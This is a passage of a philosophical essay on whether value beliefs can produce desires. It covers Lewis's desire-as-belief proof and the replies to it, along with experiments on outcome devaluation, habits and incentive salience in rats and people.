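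Pollock wrote that the inference by which an agent adds new values as it learns about the world is what Millgram calls "practical induction". They agree that experience can teach people what to pursue as well as how to get it, but they disagree about what pleasure is. Pollock holds that liking one's situation is a feeling that need not be about anything, and that a person who knows all the relevant facts can't be wrong to value what she likes. Millgram holds that pleasure is a judgment about its object, which can be wrong even when someone has all the other facts.

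Millgram seems to be trying to give the account that Pollock found missing, by explaining how an agent could learn what is objectively good by observing it through pleasure. But other people can check whether the milk is in the refrigerator by looking, whereas they often disagree about what is pleasant, and we don't usually think that one of them must be mistaken. Millgram answers that different things are desirable for different people, so we should expect their pleasures to differ. This is reasonable, but it leaves few ways to find out that someone's pleasure has misled her, apart from waiting to see whether she regrets it. An engineer who wanted to build Michelle could give an artificial agent a signal that responded to reviving plants and a procedure for generalising from it. To build Millgram's version of her, the engineer would also have to know what the signal was supposed to detect.

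## Proofs about desire and beliefs about goodness

If value beliefs produce desires, a rational agent's desires ought to match its value beliefs. The simplest match would be to want each thing exactly as strongly as one believes it to be good. David Lewis proved that an agent can't keep doing this if it also follows two standard rules for averaging over what might happen and for learning from evidence. His proof uses only elementary probability, but philosophers have disagreed since 1988 about which of its premises to reject.

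### Jeffrey's measure of desirability

Lewis used a decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. It describes an agent with two numbers for each situation type. Probability, from 0 to 1, is how likely the agent thinks the situation is. Desirability is how much the agent would welcome the news that it occurs. Despite its name, desirability doesn't measure how much anyone ought to want the situation.

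A situation type can come true in better and worse ways. Jeffrey's rule is that its desirability is the average of the desirabilities of those ways, each weighted by how likely it is if the type comes true:

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A and Sᵢ)

Here V is desirability, P is probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The Sᵢ are alternatives of which exactly one must be true.

Suppose a woman has applied for a job in Lisbon and thinks she has a 20% chance of getting it. She thinks that if she gets it, there is a 75% chance she will love it, which she values at 8, and a 25% chance she will hate it, which she values at −4. The desirability of getting the job is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × (−4) = 5. If the desirability of not getting it is −1.25, the desirability of her overall prospects is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−1.25) = 0. Zero on this scale represents what she expects now, so good news has a positive value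 and bad news has a negative one.

News of an event can be welcome because of what the event indicates as well as what it causes. A woman who only goes walking when the sun is out would be pleased to hear that she will walk tomorrow, partly because it means sunshine. Jeffrey's theory includes the sunshine in the value of walking, so philosophers call it "evidential". "Causal" decision theory includes only what the walk would cause.

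### The thesis

Lewis wanted to defend Hume against one sort of opponent, who holds that believing a thing to be good necessarily brings a desire for it. He expressed this opponent's view as an equation, which he called the desire-as-belief thesis:

V(A) = P(A°)

A° (pronounced "A halo") is the claim that A would be good. In the simplest version, things are either good or not good, and desirability runs from 0 for what a person is sure is not good to 1 for what they are sure is good. If a woman is 60% sure that it would be good for her town to build a bridge, the thesis implies that she wants the bridge to degree 0.6.

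The thesis fails as a description of people. Adrian Piper, in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, objects that Lewis cites nobody who holds the view. Piper also gives everyday counterexamples, such as someone who believes that trading in his car would be good but still wants to keep his 1956 Volkswagen forever. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, therefore read the thesis as a claim about rational agents only, and credit Ruth Weintraub with pointing out that it would not otherwise be interesting.

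This reading makes the thesis a weaker argument against Hume because, as Bradley and Stefánsson point out, some Humeans, such as Michael Smith, allow that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs. The value doesn't have to be objective either, since A° could mean that A would satisfy the agent's considered desires. If Lewis's proof works, it is a problem for nearly anyone who thinks that a rational person's desires match her opinions about what is desirable.

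### The proof

Lewis gave a long algebraic proof in his first paper and a simpler one in *Desire as belief II* (Lewis, 1999), which first appeared in 1996. The simpler proof assumes that a rational agent learns by "conditionalizing". This means that when the agent learns A, its new probability for any claim is its old probability for that claim given A. The proof also assumes that the value of each situation token stays the same when the agent's beliefs change. Finally, it assumes that the thesis holds both before and after the agent learns something, with A° standing for the same claim throughout.

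When the agent learns A, it rules out every token in which A is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. The desirability of A was an average over just those other tokens, so it doesn't change. Philosophers call this premise Invariance. By the thesis, the desirability of A was equal to P(A°) before the agent learned A, and must now be equal to the new probability of A°, which is P(A° | A). It follows that

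P(A° | A) = P(A°)

In other words, "A is good" must be independent of A. Learning that the town will build the bridge must not change the woman's confidence that the bridge is a good idea. This must hold in every belief state a rational agent can reach, which Lewis showed is impossible.

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the town will build the bridge and an independent 1/2 chance that building it would be good. Then a well-informed friend tells her that at least one of these is true, but not which.

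| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built, and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that the bridge would be good has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Given that the town builds it, the probability is still 1/2, so the bridge's being good is no longer independent of its being built. Her desire for the bridge is also still 1/2, because her friend's news ruled out none of the ways the town might build it. The thesis is now false of her, because her degree of desire for the bridge is lower than her degree of belief that it would be good.

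The gap can be much larger. If the bridge and its goodness each start with a probability of 1/10, the same news raises the probability of goodness to about 0.53 and leaves the desire at 0.1. Hájek and Pettit conclude that the thesis would still fail if it only required desires to be close to beliefs, or proportional to them.

Other philosophers strengthened the result. Byrne and Hájek proved a stronger version of the simpler argument. Arló Costa, Collins and Levi concluded in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) that only an agent with no doubts or no preferences could obey the thesis.

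### Is it the right equation?

Huw Price suggested in 1989 that an agent should want A as strongly as it would believe A to be good if A were true:

V(A) = P(A° | A)

The bridge example doesn't refute this version, because both sides stay at 1/2. Learning A doesn't refute it either, because conditionalizing on A a second time changes nothing.

Lewis accepted that his proof did not refute Price's version, but thought that version was equivalent to a much stronger claim. Every detail of a situation token is settled, including whether it is good, so the probability that it is good, given that it obtains, is 1 or 0. By Jeffrey's rule, the desirability of A is the average of these ones and zeros across the tokens in which A is true. If G is the claim that a good token obtains, that average is the probability of G given A, and Price's equation becomes V(A) = P(G | A).

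If G is the same for everybody, rational people with the same beliefs must want the same things. Campbell (2017) explains in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that Lewis was targeting a more moderate opponent, who allows equally rational and well-informed people to value different things. Lewis called the conditional version "not the right form of anti-Humeanism", but he didn't try to refute it. A designer who wanted every copy of an agent to pursue the same good could use the conditional equation without conflicting with Lewis's proof.

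The original equation also has a fault unrelated to learning. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, so by the thesis your desire to save her is close to 1. But saving both friends seems about twice as desirable as saving one, and no probability can exceed 1. To keep the desire to save both within that limit, you would have to be at most 50% sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends overboard, you could be at most about 17% sure that saving any one of them would be good.

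"Twice as desirable" has a definite meaning here, even though the numbers on a scale of desirability are partly arbitrary, because the thesis itself fixes 0 and 1. Suppose losing both friends is certainly bad. Then saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann if you would be equally happy with Ann's certain rescue or a 50% chance of rescuing both and otherwise neither. People can surely have that preference without being irrational. The simple thesis confuses being sure that something is good with thinking it very good.

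Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person wants a thing to the degree that she expects good from it. If Gᵢ is the claim that the world is good to degree i, then

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

If goodness comes in degrees, you can be nearly certain that the world will be good to degree 5 if you save Ann and to degree 10 if you save both friends. Broome avoids Lewis's proof because his probabilities are conditional on A. Degrees of goodness alone wouldn't be enough, since Lewis extended his proof to a thesis with many degrees. Broome's equation is Jeffrey's rule with the tokens sorted by how good they are, so an agent that follows Jeffrey's rule always satisfies it.

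For the same reason, the equation can't settle the dispute with Hume. Broome thought both sides should accept it, and that they disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. His proposal shows that desires can match value beliefs perfectly without contradiction, but not which of them an agent has to have first.

Some critics think Lewis attacked a view no sensible opponent of Hume would hold. Campbell counts Weintraub and Daskal among those who reply this way and offer better versions of the view, which the proof doesn't refute. These critics deny that V(A) = P(A°) is a fair translation of the idea that beliefs about what is good can move us. The example of Ann and Bob is a good reason to agree with them about the translation, whatever one thinks of the proof.

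### Does learning that A is true leave the desire alone?

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that an opponent of Hume can avoid Lewis's proof by measuring desire with causal decision theory. Suppose sunshine adds 6 to the value of a day and a walk adds 2 in any weather. Half of all days are sunny, and a woman walks only on sunny ones. Jeffrey's measure gives a day with a walk a value of 8, because a walk means sunshine. The causal measure gives it ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5, because walking can't change the weather. If she learns that she will walk tomorrow, she infers that it will be sunny, and the causal measure rises to 8. Learning that a proposition is true can therefore change its causal value, so Invariance, a premise of Lewis's proof, fails on the causal measure.

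Lewis himself used causal decision theory to decide what to do. But, as Hájek and Pettit explain, he thought that how desirable something is and whether to choose it are different questions, and that Jeffrey had answered the first.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, rebuilds the proof in two of the usual formulations of causal decision theory by considering agents who already know the relevant chances or how results depend on what they do. For these agents, the causal weights are the same as Jeffrey's, so the contradiction returns. The thesis survives in a third formulation if "A is good" means "if A were the case, things would be good".

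Williams thinks the third formulation gives terrible advice. In his example, you can have one sweet, or play a game in which someone tosses a coin a great many times. If every toss lands heads, you go to hell. Otherwise you get two sweets. On some theories of what "would" means, it is simply true that the coin wouldn't land heads every time. According to the third formulation, hell then gets no weight and you should play. A defender could choose a different theory of "would", but the case of Ann and Bob refutes the simple thesis on the causal measure too, so the causal reply still needs degrees of goodness.

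Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance even on Jeffrey's own measure. If desirability is the value of news, news the agent already has is worth nothing. The woman in the first example values getting the job in Lisbon at 5. Once she knows she has it, hearing the news again is worth 0. They cite Socrates, who says in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't have. Economists' usual test gives the same result, since nobody would pay to bring about something they know has already happened.

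Lewis argued for Invariance on the grounds that a situation token includes every detail, even which things are good, so an agent can evaluate a token without consulting its own opinions about goodness. He considered a token in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terrible pain forever. He said he would have to value this token highly, though he gave it hardly any chance of being real. Bradley and Stefánsson object that the argument requires each token to settle even whether that token itself would be good. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without believing in any such self-evaluating claims.

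The disagreement seems to be largely about where to put zero on the scale of value. A climber can measure heights from sea level or from where she is standing. On the second measure, a summit 500 metres above her camp has a height of zero once she reaches it, though the mountain hasn't changed. Similarly, Invariance is true if we keep the value of each token fixed, and false if we measure value from what the agent currently expects. Both measures rank the tokens in the same order. According to Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Jeffrey himself accepted a thesis that implies Invariance, so it was not odd for Lewis to assume it.

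Measuring desirability from current expectations doesn't save the simple thesis. On that measure, once the agent learns A, the desirability of A becomes the same neutral value, whatever A is. The thesis then requires the probability that A is good to equal that value. A mother who learned that her son had survived an operation would be exactly as confident that his survival was good as she would have been that his death was good, had she learned that he had died. This is absurd if "good" keeps its meaning, so anyone who rejects Invariance and keeps the thesis must let the meaning change.

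### Does "A is good" keep the same content?

Hájek and Pettit were the first of these critics to make the change of content their main reply. They accept Lewis's proof against the thesis he stated, in which A° is the same claim for every agent and every state of belief. But they argue that what makes a thing good may depend partly on the agent's state of mind. When the woman hears her friend's news about the bridge, "the bridge is good" may then express a different claim, whose probability may still match her desire.

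Lewis anticipated this reply and called it "too easy". If we may choose a new claim for each state of mind, we only need to find one with the right probability. Yet sometimes no such claim exists. After the friend's news, the woman has three possibilities left, each with a probability of 1/3. Combinations of them have probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so none matches a desire of 1/2. She would need to distinguish more possibilities, for example by whether a coin lands heads. More seriously, a claim chosen for its probability may have nothing to do with the bridge being good.

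Hájek and Pettit answer that some familiar theories of value give a principled way to choose the claim. On one of them, "this is good" means "I approve of this". Its content then depends on the speaker, and what makes it true changes with her attitudes. The usual objection is that two people who argue about the bridge would not be disagreeing, since each would be reporting her own approval. Hájek and Pettit reply that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval suggests that one of them has made a mistake, which gives them something to discuss.

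This theory avoids Lewis's proof, but it doesn't much help someone who thinks value beliefs come first, because a woman who believes she approves of the bridge has presumably formed the approval already. Their second example is more helpful. Many moral theories hold that the right act is the one that produces the most good by the agent's own estimate of what will happen. An agent's belief that an act is right in this sense depends on its other beliefs about goodness and consequences, and that belief could produce a desire to do the act.

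Bradley and Stefánsson need the content to change for a different reason. Broome's equation follows from Jeffrey's rule, but it seems to imply Invariance, which they reject. They solve this problem by holding that claims about degrees of goodness change content when the agent learns something. Before the woman hears about the job, the tokens in which she gets it and loves it are good to degree 8, and those in which she gets it and hates it are good to degree −4. After she hears, her expectations have risen by 5, so the same tokens are good to degrees 3 and −9. The average is now 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−9) = 0, as their measure requires.

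This is less mysterious than it sounds, since a degree of goodness on this scale is just how much better a token is than what she currently expects. The order of the tokens hasn't changed, so even someone who thinks goodness is objective can accept this. A draft of the paper, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), also compares its proposal with Hájek and Pettit's. Their version has only two levels of goodness, so the example of Ann and Bob refutes it.

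Campbell argues that Lewis's proof is unsound even if Invariance is true. Let H be the claim that something good is the case. It would trivially be good for something good to be the case, so by the thesis the desirability of H is 1 and that of its negation is 0. The desirability of the agent's prospects as a whole is the probability-weighted average of these two values, which is the probability of H. Campbell then supposes that the agent learns A, and he derives V(A) = P(H | A). By the thesis, V(A) also equals P(A°), so P(A°) = P(H | A). He concludes that "A is good" is a disguised conditional claim, and that Lewis was not entitled to treat A and A° as independent claims that may or may not be true together.

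The derivation is correct given its premises, but it seems to help Lewis more than Campbell. If A° is an ordinary claim, the friend can tell the woman that either A or A° is true. This raises the probability of A° but doesn't change P(H | A), so the equation Campbell derived fails. The thesis therefore implies something that can't be true in general, which suggests that the thesis is false. Lewis had proved in 1976 that no ordinary claim's probability can always equal a given conditional probability. Broome cited this result as a reason not to identify the probability that A is good with a probability conditional on A.

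Campbell anticipates this reply, and says that it would be a different argument from Lewis's and that the 1976 result is itself controversial. One can resist the result by denying that conditionals state facts, so that nobody could learn "A or A°" as a piece of information. But then the belief that the bridge would be good could be neither true nor false, and few opponents of Hume want that.

### Can an agent learn just anything?

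The friend's message about the bridge is odd because it mixes a fact about what the town will do with a value judgment. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that without such messages the thesis and Invariance can both hold. They describe each possible world by a factual part and an evaluative part, and multiply the probabilities of the two parts to get the probability of the world. Learning a fact then never changes a belief about value. If the thesis applies only to factual claims, and "A is good" is always purely evaluative, learning facts never breaks the match.

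Bradley and List conclude that three claims can't all be true: that desire always equals the belief that a thing is desirable, that learning a thing is true never changes the desire for it (Invariance), and that facts are sometimes correlated with values. A Humean rejects the first claim. Bradley and List's construction leaves out the correlation. Someone who thinks that facts and values are correlated can keep the first claim and reject Invariance, which Bradley and List think is implausible in that case anyway. A decathlete who is good at the high jump but slow over 100 metres may hope for a scoring system that favours jumpers. If she learns that she will run a fast 100 metres, she may hope for a different system.

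Their construction works for an agent whose beliefs about value concern basic principles, such as whether suffering is bad, because ordinary facts like flight times don't bear on those principles. It is much less suited to judgments like "foreign travel is good", because the traveller changes her mind when she learns about the food and the flights. They suggest that the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only complete descriptions of the facts. The agent could then work out the desirability of travel by averaging over those descriptions, which is close to what Broome proposed.

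Williams accepts that rational agents may learn by conditionalizing, but he doubts a related premise, that an agent could learn any claim without learning anything else. He doesn't find it obvious that anyone can receive purely factual news without changing some of her judgments about what is good, all things considered. This is plausible as psychology, but a defender of the thesis would have to say which news can't be received this way and why, since people can certainly hear and understand the friend's message about the bridge.

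Byrne and Hájek suggest a second escape, that the refutation may apply only to extremely idealised agents. The proof concerns an agent that has an exact probability for every claim and recalculates them all perfectly whenever it learns something, which no real person does. This doesn't much help someone who holds the thesis as an ideal, because the proof shows that the ideal is inconsistent with other ideals he presumably accepts. It is more helpful to someone who claims only that people's value beliefs roughly control their desires.

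### Goals from expected liking

Under Pollock's rule, the value of a situation type is a conditional expectation of liking, much like Broome's expectation of good, and not the probability that something is good. The rule can handle the case of Ann and Bob, because an agent can expect to like saving two friends twice as much as saving one. Lewis's proof doesn't apply to the rule, because learning that a situation occurs doesn't change an expectation already conditional on its occurring.

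The man with the party invitation valued going at 0.2, because he expected three parties in ten to be good (+10) and the rest bad (−4). Suppose he also thinks he is 50% likely to go, whether or not the party is good. A friend who knows what will happen tells him, "Either you'll go or it will be a good party, or both." The probability of a good party rises to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. If he used this number, he would value going at about 2.5. But given that he goes, the probability of a good party is still 0.3, so going is still worth 0.2. Such messages could fool an agent designed to use the wrong probability, but not one that follows Pollock's formula.

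Taken literally, the formula has a weakness that a causal decision theorist would notice. It counts only the liking that the walk causes, but it still treats the walk as evidence about the weather. Suppose the woman enjoys walking in sunshine, hates it in the rain, and so far has walked only on sunny days. Given that she walks, it is almost certainly sunny, so her expected liking is high. If she has to choose without knowing the weather, that figure is too high, because deciding to walk won't stop the rain. She should use her own estimate of the weather instead.

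Pollock's theory also clarifies the dispute about Invariance. Likability already assumes true and complete beliefs, so the likability of a token doesn't change when the agent learns something. In this respect, Pollock's agent is like Lewis's. But Socrates and Jeffrey are right that something stops being a goal once the agent learns it is bound to happen, like the sunrise, even though its value stays the same, as Lewis holds.

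Lewis's objection to the conditional version doesn't apply to agents of this kind. Two such agents could agree about every fact, including that one likes skiing and the other doesn't, and still form different goals, because each follows a rule about its own likes.

None of the proofs covers changes in what the agent likes. If a bad oyster makes a man dislike all oysters, tokens in which he eats them are now worth less to him. More than his probabilities have changed, so conditionalizing doesn't describe what happened. An agent of Pollock's kind would have to notice the change and update its stored values, and the proofs don't show whether it would do this well.

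### Coherence and machinery

The proof shows that an agent obeying Lewis's original equation makes bad trades, but an engineer could still build one. After every piece of news, the program would look up the probability that the bridge was good and record that number as its desire for the bridge. After the friend's message, it would want the bridge to degree 2/3, while believing that a bridge, if built, had only a 50% chance of being good. It would therefore give up a 60% chance of something certainly good in exchange for the bridge.

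Coherence doesn't show how an agent works, either. Suppose one program starts with a written list of desires for various outcomes, and another predicts how much it will like them. If they arrive at the same probabilities and desirabilities, Jeffrey's theory describes them identically. Williams similarly writes that the mathematics doesn't determine what plays the part of desire, which might be a belief. Byrne and Hájek's third escape is that decision theory may be unable to express the opposition to Hume. They are right if that opposition is a claim about which state produces which, because the theory represents how strong beliefs and desires are but not where they came from.

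## Experiments on how animals and people come to want things

Jeffrey's theory represents how much an agent wants something, but not why. Experimenters can investigate why by changing what an animal or person knows about a reward, then watching whether they still work for it. If agents' goals come from stored information about value, new information should change what they pursue even before they next get the reward.

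### Spoiling a reward

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson developed a test of this kind, called outcome devaluation. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment in which Adams taught animals to press a lever for food. He next gave them the food together with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea, so that they developed an aversion to the food. He then returned them to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

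The lever must deliver no food during the test, because a rat that got a pellet could taste it, find it disgusting and stop. If the rat presses less than before even though no pellets arrive, it must be combining two things it learned earlier: that pressing brings this food, and that the food is nasty. A rat with only a reflex to press at the sight of the lever would press as much as before, since nothing has weakened the reflex.

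After rats came to dislike a food, those with moderate practice at pressing a lever for it pressed less, but those with much more practice kept pressing. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* defines a goal-directed action as one an animal performs with the goal represented in memory, and a habit as one it performs without that representation.

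An animal might also press less because it feels ill or full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controlled for this by letting mice drink their fill for 45 minutes before each test. Before one test they drank the flavour they had been pressing for, and before another they drank a different flavour. They drank about the same amount each time, so fullness could not explain a difference in pressing. Mice with limited practice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had been pressing for.

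These results are strong evidence that rats and mice have goals, and not just reflexes like the cockroach's. They are much weaker evidence about where the goals come from. Nausea may have removed the rat's desire for the food, in which case a Humean rat, which wants food and knows how to get it, would stop pressing. A rat of Pollock's kind would also stop, but because it expected to dislike the food. The test can distinguish both kinds of rat from one that presses out of habit, but it can't show which of the two kinds a rat is.

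Long practice doesn't always produce habits, even in rats. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) rewarded rats according to how many times they pressed a lever, and found that goal-directed control seemed to grow with practice. Habits develop more easily when a reward becomes available after a certain time, however fast the animal presses. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after drinking some for free.

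### Trying to produce habits in people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in 2009 that practice had the same effect on people. Thirty-one people lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn two snacks, with a different pattern on the screen for each snack. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. The 16 people who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while the 15 who had practised for three days kept pressing.

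In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), De Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by giving people more practice. The last two attempts closely copied the snack experiment, but without the scanner.

| What people worked for | People | Less practice | More practice | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected one wrist |
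| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| Pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture | Researchers announced a "stock market crash" |
| Snacks, in New York | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |
| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |

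People adjusted in all five experiments. In the shock experiment, for example, they cut their responses by 74% on the side that was now safe and by 2% on the other. Extra practice did not reliably make them less flexible in any experiment. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but the people with the most practice adjusted about as well as those with the least. De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might have made people less flexible. They mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, and some took 254.

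Later researchers also failed to find the effect of practice, but disagreed about the reason. Pool, Gera and colleagues, including Tricomi, repeated the snack experiment in several laboratories (*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*, 2022). Many people kept pressing for the snack they had just filled up on, whether they had practised for one day or three. Pool and colleagues suggested that one day was enough to form a habit.

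Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, thought it more likely that these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and might have wanted it later. The researchers therefore used money. They taught 107 students to press keys for two rewards, then told them that one of the two would now cost them money. Practice again made no reliable difference to how much people adjusted. Seventy-one adjusted sharply, while the other 36 changed much less.

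Those 36 also rated the costly outcome as more pleasant than the other students did, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the instructions. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from two of the snack experiments, they similarly found that people pressed more if the snack had lost less of its appeal. In the money experiment, students with more practice were more likely to adjust (40 out of 52, against 31 out of 55), the opposite of what a growing habit would produce. The link between ratings and behaviour was only moderate, so misunderstanding probably doesn't account for everyone who kept pressing. But experimenters can't assume that a person who keeps pressing is no longer acting on a goal.

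A different test of habits also failed to detect them. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, the experimenters changed whether people had to press to get the reward, and those with three days of practice were again as flexible as the rest.

People do have habits, though. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which people made the response they had practised when they had to respond very fast, but made the right one when they had more time. People in most laboratory tasks have time to think, and they may use it to override a habit that would otherwise show.

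The popcorn experiment gives some reason to doubt that the man who reaches for another handful of stale peanuts wants them. He seemed to want something he didn't expect to enjoy, but he may be reaching out of habit, just because the bowl is there. Someone could test this by moving him to another room, or by making him walk to the kitchen for the next handful. If he goes to the kitchen, habit is a poor explanation.

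The money experiment bears more directly on the source of goals. Like the traveller who gives up her plans on a doctor's advice, the students changed what they worked for because of what they were told, in this case a sentence in the instructions. They had not yet lost any money, so no bad experience could have conditioned them. A Humean will point out that they wanted money all along and only learned that pressing one key had become a bad way to get it.

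### What a hungry rat has to find out

A rat that gets sick from a food can learn from that unpleasant experience. Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine used hunger to investigate how a rat learns that a food has become more attractive. Food is more pleasant to a hungry animal, as water is to a thirsty one. Researchers call this effect alliesthesia, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. One might naturally expect hunger to make a rat work harder for any food it knows how to get.

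Balleine taught rats to press a lever for food when they were not very hungry, then tested them when they were hungry, without delivering any food. Hunger made them press more only if they had already eaten that food while hungry, away from the lever. Likewise, rats that had learned to press while hungry slowed down when full only if they had previously eaten the food while full. Dickinson and Balleine called this process incentive learning.

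Something similar happens to people. A man who falls ill a few hours after eating oysters may happily order them again the next month, and learn that he can no longer stand them only when he tastes one. His body's reaction to oysters has changed, but he keeps seeking them out until he discovers this.

This is the animal experiment that best fits Pollock's theory. Hunger changes how much a rat will like the food, but the rat doesn't work harder for it until it has had the chance to learn this from experience. A built-in drive that sent hungry rats after every known source of food would have made them press harder straight away. Hungry rats will still eat what is in front of them without this experience, as Pollock's infant does. So hunger seems to make a rat eat without any learning, but to make it press a lever for a food only once it has learned what that food is worth to it when hungry.

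The rat need not have a belief about what it will enjoy, because it may have stored only a higher value for that food in that state, and this value may control how hard it presses.

### The attraction of a disgusting taste

If animals could want only what they had learned they liked, no animal could suddenly want something it had always found disgusting. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this on 12 rats. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube delivered brine about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats gaped in disgust. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third came before nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the brine lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

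After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of a severe salt shortage. None of the rats had ever been short of salt. The next day, the researchers presented the levers again without brine or sugar water. The rats went to the brine lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no more interest in the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third, so the drugs had not just made them more active or more interested in levers.

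The rats did not taste the brine again until later that day, when they showed 40 times as many signs of enjoying it as they ever had before. Several days later, when they had had plenty of salt, the lever attracted them much less. They had not tasted the strong brine in the meantime, so they could not have learned that it had become unpleasant again.

The sample was small, but the effect was very large and appeared in essentially every rat. The result also agrees with earlier experiments. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that had tasted salt mixed with something sour or bitter. When short of salt, these rats sought out the sour or bitter liquid without the salt, although they had not yet tasted salt while short of it.

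Zhang and colleagues proposed a formula for this. In a simple form, the attraction of a cue at the moment the animal meets it is

W = r + log κ + γV

Here r is the value the animal has learned for what the cue predicts, V is the learned value of whatever comes after that, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later things count for less. κ (kappa) represents the animal's present bodily state. If the rat is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. Suppose the rat has learned a value of −3 for the brine, and V is 0 because nothing of value follows. In its normal state, W is −3 and the rat avoids the lever. If a salt shortage raises κ to 150, the natural logarithm is about 5, W becomes +2, and the rat approaches. To fit the experiment, κ has to rise only for cues that predict salt, because the other levers did not become more attractive.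 The formula doesn't explain how the rat's brain picks out those cues. The rat must at least remember that this lever predicts saltiness, not just something bad.

This is good evidence against the view that wants depend only on past pleasures. It is also evidence for a built-in drive, much like one of Pollock's optative dispositions. The salt-starved rats didn't have to learn that salt was good for them, but they had to learn from experience which lever went with salt before the drive could attract them to it.

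The experiment may not be a clear case of wanting without liking, as people often describe it. The rats did approach something they had never liked. But towards the end of the lever's appearances, more than 80% of them also licked their lips or paws, as rats do when they taste something pleasant, even though no brine had arrived. They may have been anticipating a pleasant taste. A defender of Pollock could therefore say that the shortage changed what the rats expected to like, and that they wanted it as a result. On that reading, the built-in part is a rule for predicting liking. Pollock's agent learns what it likes from experience, so this rule would have to be added, but the agent's goals would still depend on what it expects to like.

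Other experiments make a stronger case for wanting without liking. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated part of the hypothalamus in rats, which made them eat eagerly. The rats didn't show more signs of enjoying a sweet taste during the stimulation, and if anything they showed more disgust. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats liking, wanting and learning as separate components of reward. Robinson and Berridge think that drugs can sensitise the brain's system for wanting, so that an addict craves a drug intensely, and may crave it even when he knows it will be unpleasant. Locke's drunkard would be an example. If they are right, his problem isn't a mistaken value belief, and correcting his beliefs won't cure him.

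The brain mechanism is less certain than the behaviour. In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that brain cells produce after they have been active. The combination of salt shortage and brine lever raised Fos by as much as 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens, an area that receives the chemical messenger dopamine. But activity in an area doesn't show that the area causes the wanting. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking the dopamine receptors there didn't affect rats' appetite for salt. That experiment tested the appetite for salt itself rather than the attraction of a cue, so both findings may be correct.

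Experience can also change the built-in appetite. In *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, Greenwood and colleagues (2014) gave rats only strongly salted water to drink for 24 hours. This one experience changed the rats' later preference for salt.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Dickinson's rats had to taste a food while hungry before they would work harder for it, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the brine lever at once. This might be because a salt shortage triggers a special instinct that hunger may not. But Robinson and Berridge cite work by Dickinson in which rats short of salt also failed to work for it until they had tasted it again.

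They suggest the difference lies in what the rat has to do. Their own rats had a distinctive cue in front of them, and the cue itself became attractive. Similarly, a hungry person may have no plan to eat until he passes a bakery and smells the bread. A rat that has to decide whether to perform some action instead relies on its memory of what the action led to and how good that was, and it remembers brine only as disgusting.

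This explanation is plausible, but the two cases are hard to separate cleanly. In a 1968 study, rats short of salt did press a lever more if it had previously delivered salt. Robinson and Berridge point out that such a lever is both a cue for salt and a means of getting it, so either could account for the pressing. If they are right that cues and remembered consequences work differently, the same animal gets its wants from two sources. Its attraction to a cue can reverse when the state of its body changes, but it has to learn the value of a consequence from experience. Neither learned values nor built-in drives alone would then account for all of a rat's goals.

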